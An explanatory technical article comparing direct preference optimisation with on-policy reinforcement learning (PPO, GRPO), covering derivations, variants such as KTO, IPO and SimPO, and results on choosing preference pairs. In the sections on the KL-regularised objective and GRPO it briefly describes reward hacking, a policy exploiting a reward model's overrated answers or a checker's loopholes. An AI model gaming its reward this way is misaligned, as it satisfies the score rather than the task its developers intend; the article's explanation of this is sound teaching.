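# Direct preference optimisation and on-policy reinforcement learning: what data each needs and when each works

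## What does each method learn from?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the text in a very large corpus, then fine-tune it to give useful answers and not just plausible continuations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and on-policy reinforcement learning are two ways to do this fine-tuning. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

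*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using a scoring model trained on human judgements and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler way to learn from the same kind of judgement. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a lighter variant of PPO that spread after the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

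### The model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the complete answer is the action, so "the policy" means the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to possible answers.

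Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or sometimes a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Demonstrations are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is rarely one correct text for a model to imitate.

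The SFT model has a further use. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and discourage the policy from drifting too far from that copy. They measure the drift with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, a policy that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.19, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has a divergence of about 0.64.

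### From preferences to a reward

Suppose a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests saying that you were busy and the professor will have to deal with it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give this as an example of a preference pair. The label records which answer is better but not by how much, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

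$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer one unit ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two units ahead wins 88%. Adding ten to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, not its absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

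A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

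These labels are noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers left out of their training data with about 70% accuracy. A single score per answer also cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, however much data there is. A group can have such preferences even when each member is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three labellers, in which two prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

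### The on-policy loop

With a source of scores in place, on-policy reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. These need no human-written answers and no preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them.
2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the answers.
4. Update the policy so that better-scoring answers become more probable, then start again with the updated policy.

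When the scores come from a reward model, the usual goal is the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from the set $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model, with a weight $\beta$ that the developer sets. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy can move towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps answers varied by stopping the policy from collapsing onto one high-reward answer.

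Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the answer is a string of discrete tokens and no gradient passes from the score back through the choice of each token. Reinforcement learning instead estimates the gradient from sampled answers. DPO starts from the same objective but converts it into a classification loss on preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model.

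### PPO and GRPO

PPO is older than its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Sampling is costly, so they wanted to make several updates from each batch, but repeated updates on the same data can push a policy destructively far. Their remedy works on the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample. For a language model, each action at this level is a token. PPO maximises the average of

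$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good token earns no further credit once the increase reaches 20%, and lowering the probability of a bad one earns none beyond a 20% cut. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip at 0.2. With neither a clip nor a penalty the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

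PPO estimates the expected reward with a second trained network, the value network, which predicts the reward still to come at each token. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this is a burden for language models because the value network is typically about as large as the policy and has to learn a value for every token, although the reward model usually scores only the last one. A full PPO run with a reward model and a KL penalty can therefore involve four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

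GRPO removes the value network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and, when there is one score per answer, every token in that answer receives the same advantage. Take four answers to a maths problem, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, there is no difference to learn from, which is one reason why group size matters. GRPO keeps PPO's clip. Its original version also keeps the KL penalty, but subtracts it directly in the training objective, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from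 the reward at each token.

GRPO can learn from the scores of a trained reward model or from an automatic check. Zeng and colleagues describe it as not requiring an estimated reward model, which is true of its best-known use but not of the algorithm in general. In *DeepSeekMath*, a trained reward model scored 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. Many later projects replaced the reward model with an automatic check. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which concerns mathematical reasoning with tools, uses a rule-based verifier for the reward and has no KL penalty in its objective. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also uses correctness as the only reward for its mathematics training, and omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify with an automatic check because the policy has no learned reward model to exploit, though a badly written check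 can still have loopholes.

### Two choices inside one contrast

A developer choosing between DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning is deciding both what kind of feedback to use and where the training answers come from. The developer can make these decisions separately.

The feedback may be preferences, from people or from a model used in their place, or a task score, such as a verifiable reward from comparing a final answer with a known solution or running tests on code. Even a simple check needs some care, because 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. According to Liu and colleagues, the main difficulty depends on the type of feedback. With preferences, it is estimating a hidden reward from noisy comparisons. A checker's scores are much less noisy, but correct answers may be rare, and the scores usually cover only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

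The answers may come from a fixed set collected before training, or the model may write fresh ones as it trains. Between these extremes, developers can refresh the set every so often. The common procedures fall into the grid like this:

| Feedback | Fixed set of answers | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | DPO on a fixed set | DPO on fresh answers; PPO with a reward model |
| Task scores | DPO on pairs labelled by a checker, collected once | DPO on pairs labelled by a checker, regenerated during training; GRPO with verifiable rewards |

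DPO originally used a fixed dataset. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates two answers to each prompt, people label which they prefer, and the policy is trained on these labelled pairs without further sampling. In practice, many developers reuse a public preference dataset. In both cases, the answers stay the same while the policy changes during training.

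The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, which applies DPO to fresh answers. At each training step, the current model writes two answers, another language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is used to train the current model on that preference. The judge is a language model because asking people at every step would cost too much.

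A checker can also label pairs. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), the model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and a final answer. A checker scores each attempt on its final answer alone, and each pair combines a higher-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one. DPO, with an added term that trains the model to imitate the chosen attempt, produces the next version of the model, which writes the attempts for the next round. The method falls between categories in the grid because the attempts stay fixed during each round but are regenerated before the next.

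PPO with a reward model learns from human preferences indirectly. The human labels train the reward model, which then scores answers that no person has seen. GRPO with verifiable rewards uses no preferences.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, show that these parts can be combined in many ways. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on answers collected once, refreshed every few updates, or sampled anew at every update, and with GRPO on fresh answers. They ran each setup on everyday chat prompts with a reward model and on mathematics with a checker. Scores were easy to turn into pairs. On chat prompts, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. On mathematics, they drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and skipped any prompt where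 all the answers were right or all were wrong. Turning pairs into a score for a new answer normally requires a reward model.

The table below lists what each procedure needs when training starts from a model that has already been through SFT. A developer who uses an existing reward model, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, doesn't need to collect the preference labels in the PPO row, because someone else has already collected them.

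| Procedure | Prompts | Answers before training | Labels before training | Reward model or checker | Sampling during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed set | Those in the preference data | At least two per prompt | Which answer in each pair is better | Neither | None |
| DPO on fresh answers | Any relevant prompts | None | None | A reward model or a language-model judge, to label new pairs | At least two answers per prompt, throughout |
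| DPO on pairs labelled by a checker | Tasks with checkable answers | Several per prompt if collected once; none if the model writes them in rounds | Known solutions or tests | Checker | None if collected once; otherwise several answers per prompt in each round |
| PPO with a reward model | One set for the preference data, one for the sampling loop | At least two per prompt in the preference data | Which answer in each pair is better | Reward model, trained first | At least one answer per prompt, in every batch |
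| GRPO with verifiable rewards | Tasks with checkable answers | None | Known solutions or tests | Checker | A group of answers per prompt, in every batch |

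## How does DPO learn from a pair of answers?

For any reward, a known formula gives the policy that best balances high reward against drift from the reference model. To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to give the reward in terms of the policy. Fitting the reward to preference labels therefore also fits the policy.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$. The KL-regularised objective is an average over the policy's own answers:

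$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve this definition for $r$ and put the result into the objective, the objective becomes

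$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ now appears only in the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73% when $\beta = 1$, 88% when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$.

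Developers cannot compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, which allows about $10^{51}$ answers of only ten tokens.

### Why both answers must share a prompt

Solving the definition of $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

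The second term is the one that nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so for two answers to the same prompt the term cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

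If the answers came from different prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference between their rewards would still contain $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$, so both answers in a DPO pair must share a prompt. The $\beta \log Z$ terms also cancel in a ranking of three or more answers to one prompt.

Dropping the term does not change the best policy either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves this policy the same.

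### The loss and its gradient

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Let $\ell_\theta(x, y)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, which is its log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising an average over the preference pairs:

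$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\ell_\theta(x, y)$ in place of a separate network's score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. To compute the loss for a pair, a developer runs both answers through the policy and the reference model and adds up each answer's token log-probabilities under each model, without generating any new text.

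The gradient shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ scales both changes. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is much higher than the chosen one's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

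At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, relative to the reference model, the chosen answer's log-probability then rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3. The chosen answer becomes about seven times as likely, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as likely. The margin between the implicit rewards is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. The table compares this with other changes.

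| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. The loss is therefore the same whether the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, or they fall by 2 and 7. In the second case, the chosen answer becomes about seven times less likely and the rejected one about 1,100 times less likely. The probability they lose goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than either.

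The coefficient $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty in the objective, and in the loss it sets how large a change in probability counts as one unit of reward. A 73% preference for the chosen answer corresponds to an implicit reward 1 higher than that of the rejected answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching that margin requires the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one to grow about 22,000-fold relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$, a 7.4-fold increase is enough. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

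This restraint is weaker than the derivation suggests. The objective penalises drift from the reference model across all the policy's answers, but the loss compares only the two answers in each pair. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, the loss limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its reference value.

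### What the equivalence with reinforcement learning assumes

DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model share an objective, and under ideal conditions they arrive at the same policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and add that the two optima also coincide more generally. This agreement doesn't show that the policy is right, because both methods fit the same formula to the labels and can share the error where the formula is wrong.

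The derivation also lets $\pi$ be any distribution over answers. But a real model has a limited number of parameters, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this breaks the equivalence. Three answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets their probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B, the best answer, less likely.

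Now suppose nearly all the labelled pairs compare A with C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$ to fit those labels. With $\beta = 2$, $\theta$ settles near 0.5. At that point A has a probability of about 51% and B 19%, and the average reward has dropped to 1.88. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would lower $\theta$ instead, since that makes B more likely. More labels in the same proportions would not help, even if they followed Bradley-Terry perfectly.

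A one-parameter policy with such lopsided data is an extreme case. A language model has billions of parameters, though far fewer than there are possible answers. Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable variables to the loss. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did, which is some evidence that the problem also matters in practice.

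The equivalence also requires enough data. The pairs must include the answers that matter, because the loss doesn't directly constrain the others, and there must be enough labels to show how strong each preference is. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will still all choose it about half the time. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Bradley-Terry can represent a unanimous preference only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. In DPO, widening the margin then always lowers the loss, so the loss alone doesn't limit how far training widens it.

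Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model is less prone to this in practice, because developers regularise it and its scores stay finite. The policy trained on those scores then stays closer to the reference model. Stopping training early can have a similar effect in DPO.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the equivalence also requires the best policy under the KL-regularised objective to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This seems mistaken, because the derivation doesn't depend on which answer is more probable, and the proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues has no such condition.

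Yang and colleagues identify a limit of the shared objective. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 10% and the worse one 90%, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy under this objective raises the better answer only to 23%. DPO trains the policy to favour the chosen answer more than the reference model did, but the rejected answer may still be more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 60% preference for the chosen answer, the rejected answer remains more likely if the reference model made it more than about 58 times as likely as the chosen one. Such ratios are not unusual for whole answers, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many token probabilities.

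### KTO: single answers marked good or bad

Many products collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer, with nothing to compare it to. DPO cannot use such data directly, because there is no second answer to cancel the $Z(x)$ term. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that can. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $\ell$ short for $\ell_\theta(x, y)$, the losses for a good and a bad answer are

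$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))\big]$$

The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the second answer. It is a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which the algorithm computes by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. Raising the probability of every answer also raises $z_0$, so the policy improves its objective only by learning what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for having more answers of one kind than the other.

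To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same starting model scored 40.0% after training with DPO and 53.5% after training with KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when they kept only one answer per prompt. In another experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO when they discarded up to 90% of the good answers.

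Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that noise explains part of this. DPO's gradient is largest for the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, and some of those are mislabelled. KTO's gradient shrinks for answers that look far too good or far too bad for their label, so KTO largely ignores them, but it may also ignore hard but correct examples. They therefore recommend KTO for good-or-bad labels and for noisy or contradictory preferences, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise.

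Later results are less favourable to KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with several losses in one codebase. On GSM8K, KTO scored higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (51.2% vs 49.1%) but lower at 7 billion (80.2% vs 83.9%).

### IPO: a bounded target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is the answer that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give to the problem of ever-growing margins. It uses the same pairs as DPO and keeps the reference model, but changes what the policy maximises. In place of a Bradley-Terry reward, which can be infinite, they use the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative, which can never exceed 1. The resulting loss is a squared error:

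$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\ell_\theta(x, y_w) - \ell_\theta(x, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is again the change in log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty, like $\beta$ in DPO. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, the same difference as in the worked example above. DPO would keep increasing that difference, whereas IPO reduces it if it exceeds 5. The target shrinks when labellers disagree. If four out of five choose the same answer, the total squared error for that pair is lowest at a difference of 3.

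A fixed target does not guarantee the right order either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. With $\tau = 0.1$, this happens when the rejected answer was more than about 148 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model.

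IPO's bounded target has not consistently improved accuracy either. In Li's experiments, IPO scored higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (52.2% against 49.1%) but lower at 7 billion (81.4% against 83.9%).

### SimPO: no reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, still train on pairs but remove the reference model, which saves memory and computation. They also wanted the training signal to match how a model writes. A model generates text from its own probabilities, without consulting a reference model, yet after DPO training they found that it gave the chosen answer the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average as the reward:

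$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Averaging matters because a longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability. Without it, the policy learned to write longer and worse text. The constant $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. Unlike IPO's target it is not a ceiling, and a wider margin still lowers the loss.

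SimPO's loss doesn't include a starting model, so it is no longer linked to the KL-regularised objective. Meng and colleagues report that the policy still stayed close to the starting model, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data. On AlpacaEval 2, their Mistral 7B model trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 11.8% for IPO.

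In Li's experiments, SimPO's performance relative to DPO depended heavily on model size. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 38.7% against DPO's 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but 85.8% against 83.9% at 7 billion. The settings may have affected these results, because Li lists $\beta = 0.1$ for the experiments, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters and found none significantly better than the original.

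## Why does DPO need several answers to each prompt, and how many are enough?

DPO learns from the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so two is the minimum. Developers often sample about five and keep only the best and the worst. In published tests, sampling five answers instead of two improved the trained model, often by a lot. Sampling more than five brought smaller gains, and it made some models worse when researchers kept pairing the best answer with the worst.

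### What extra answers add

DPO needs at least two answers to each prompt because the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term cancels only in the difference between two answers' rewards. Single answers are useful only for other methods, such as SFT or KTO.

Two answers to a prompt help DPO only if they differ in a useful way. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) assumes in its analysis of DPO that every prompt has some clearly different answers, since comparing near-duplicates shows little about how the policy should change. When a checker labels the answers, a pair needs one right answer and one wrong one. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, two attempts give such a pair 32% of the time, and eight attempts give at least one such pair 83% of the time.

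More answers also give more possible pairs. $K$ answers make $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, but this number overstates how much there is to learn. If we know how much better answer A is than B, and how much better B is than C, we can work out how A compares with C. So the six pairs from four answers contain only three independent differences in reward, and in general $K$ answers have $K-1$.

A developer who uses only one pair per prompt can still benefit from extra answers, because as the number of answers grows, the best one gets better and the worst one gets worse. The table shows the expected effect if rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

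| Answers | Possible pairs | Expected reward of the best | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $\mu + 0.56\sigma$ | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 4 | 6 | $\mu + 1.03\sigma$ | $2.06\sigma$ |
| 5 | 10 | $\mu + 1.16\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 8 | 28 | $\mu + 1.42\sigma$ | $2.85\sigma$ |
| 20 | 190 | $\mu + 1.87\sigma$ | $3.73\sigma$ |
| 200 | 19,900 | $\mu + 2.75\sigma$ | $5.49\sigma$ |

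Going from two answers to five doubles the expected gap. Doubling it again takes about 60 answers.

### From UltraFeedback to best against worst

Much of the research on DPO uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt. *UltraFeedback* (2023) took prompts from several existing datasets and, for each prompt, picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer it. GPT-4 then scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) gives the total as 255,864 answers, which means about 64,000 prompts.

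DPO needs pairs, so the "binarized" version of the dataset keeps two of the four answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) explains that the chosen answer is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. If the rewards were normally distributed, the expected gap between the chosen and rejected answers would be $1.37\sigma$, compared with $2.06\sigma$ between the best and worst of the four.

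Later projects have drawn on more models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a pool of 30 models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. Another common approach is to sample all the answers from the model that is about to be trained:

1. Sample about five answers to each prompt.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Take the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and discard the rest.
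4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

Meng and colleagues used five answers in this way when they tested SimPO. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared five answers with two in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They trained four models on UltraFeedback prompts and scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model. Two were base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which they first put through SFT. The other two were the "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

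| Starting model | Before DPO | Best and worst of two | Best and worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with SFT | 7.50% | 10.69% | 16.58% |
| Mistral-7B with SFT | 6.90% | 15.12% | 16.03% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75% | 31.86% | 45.23% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63% | 21.97% | 30.96% |

Both setups give DPO one pair per prompt, so the improvement comes from choosing better pairs, not from having more of them. The improvement was large for three of the models, but only 0.9 points for Mistral-7B with SFT, which could be chance. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and one near 16% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

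### Why 200 answers can be worse than five

Xiao and colleagues then increased the number of answers from 5 to 200, still pairing the best with the worst. None of the four models improved steadily. The results for Llama-3-8B with SFT went up and down, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. Mistral-7B with SFT followed a similar pattern, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before it declined. In a longer series on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.23% with 5 answers, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. Using more answers lowered the training loss, so the policy was getting better at distinguishing the two answers in each pair without writing better answers itself.

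To find out which answer in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards. They kept seven answers: the two with the highest and lowest rewards, and the five with rewards closest to $\mu+2\sigma$, $\mu+\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu-\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, each with the same kind of pair for every prompt. They trained four models on each dataset, which gave 84 policies.

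The pair $(\mu+2\sigma, \mu-2\sigma)$, with the chosen answer first, did best in most cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reached 48.18%, about three points more than with the best and worst of five answers. Pairs with similar rewards did poorly. With $(\mu+2\sigma, \mu+\sigma)$ the same model reached only 34.63%, still well above its 23.75% before DPO.

A repeat with 400 answers per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows the pattern more fully. The table again gives length-controlled win rates.

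| Rejected answer | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: nearest $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| Nearest $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| Nearest $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Nearest $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| Nearest $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| Nearest $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42% | – |

When the chosen answer was the best of 400, rejecting an average answer worked almost as well as rejecting one near $\mu-2\sigma$. The clear failures came from rejecting the very worst answer or one nearly as good as the chosen answer. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that rejecting an answer near $\mu-2\sigma$ is crucial.

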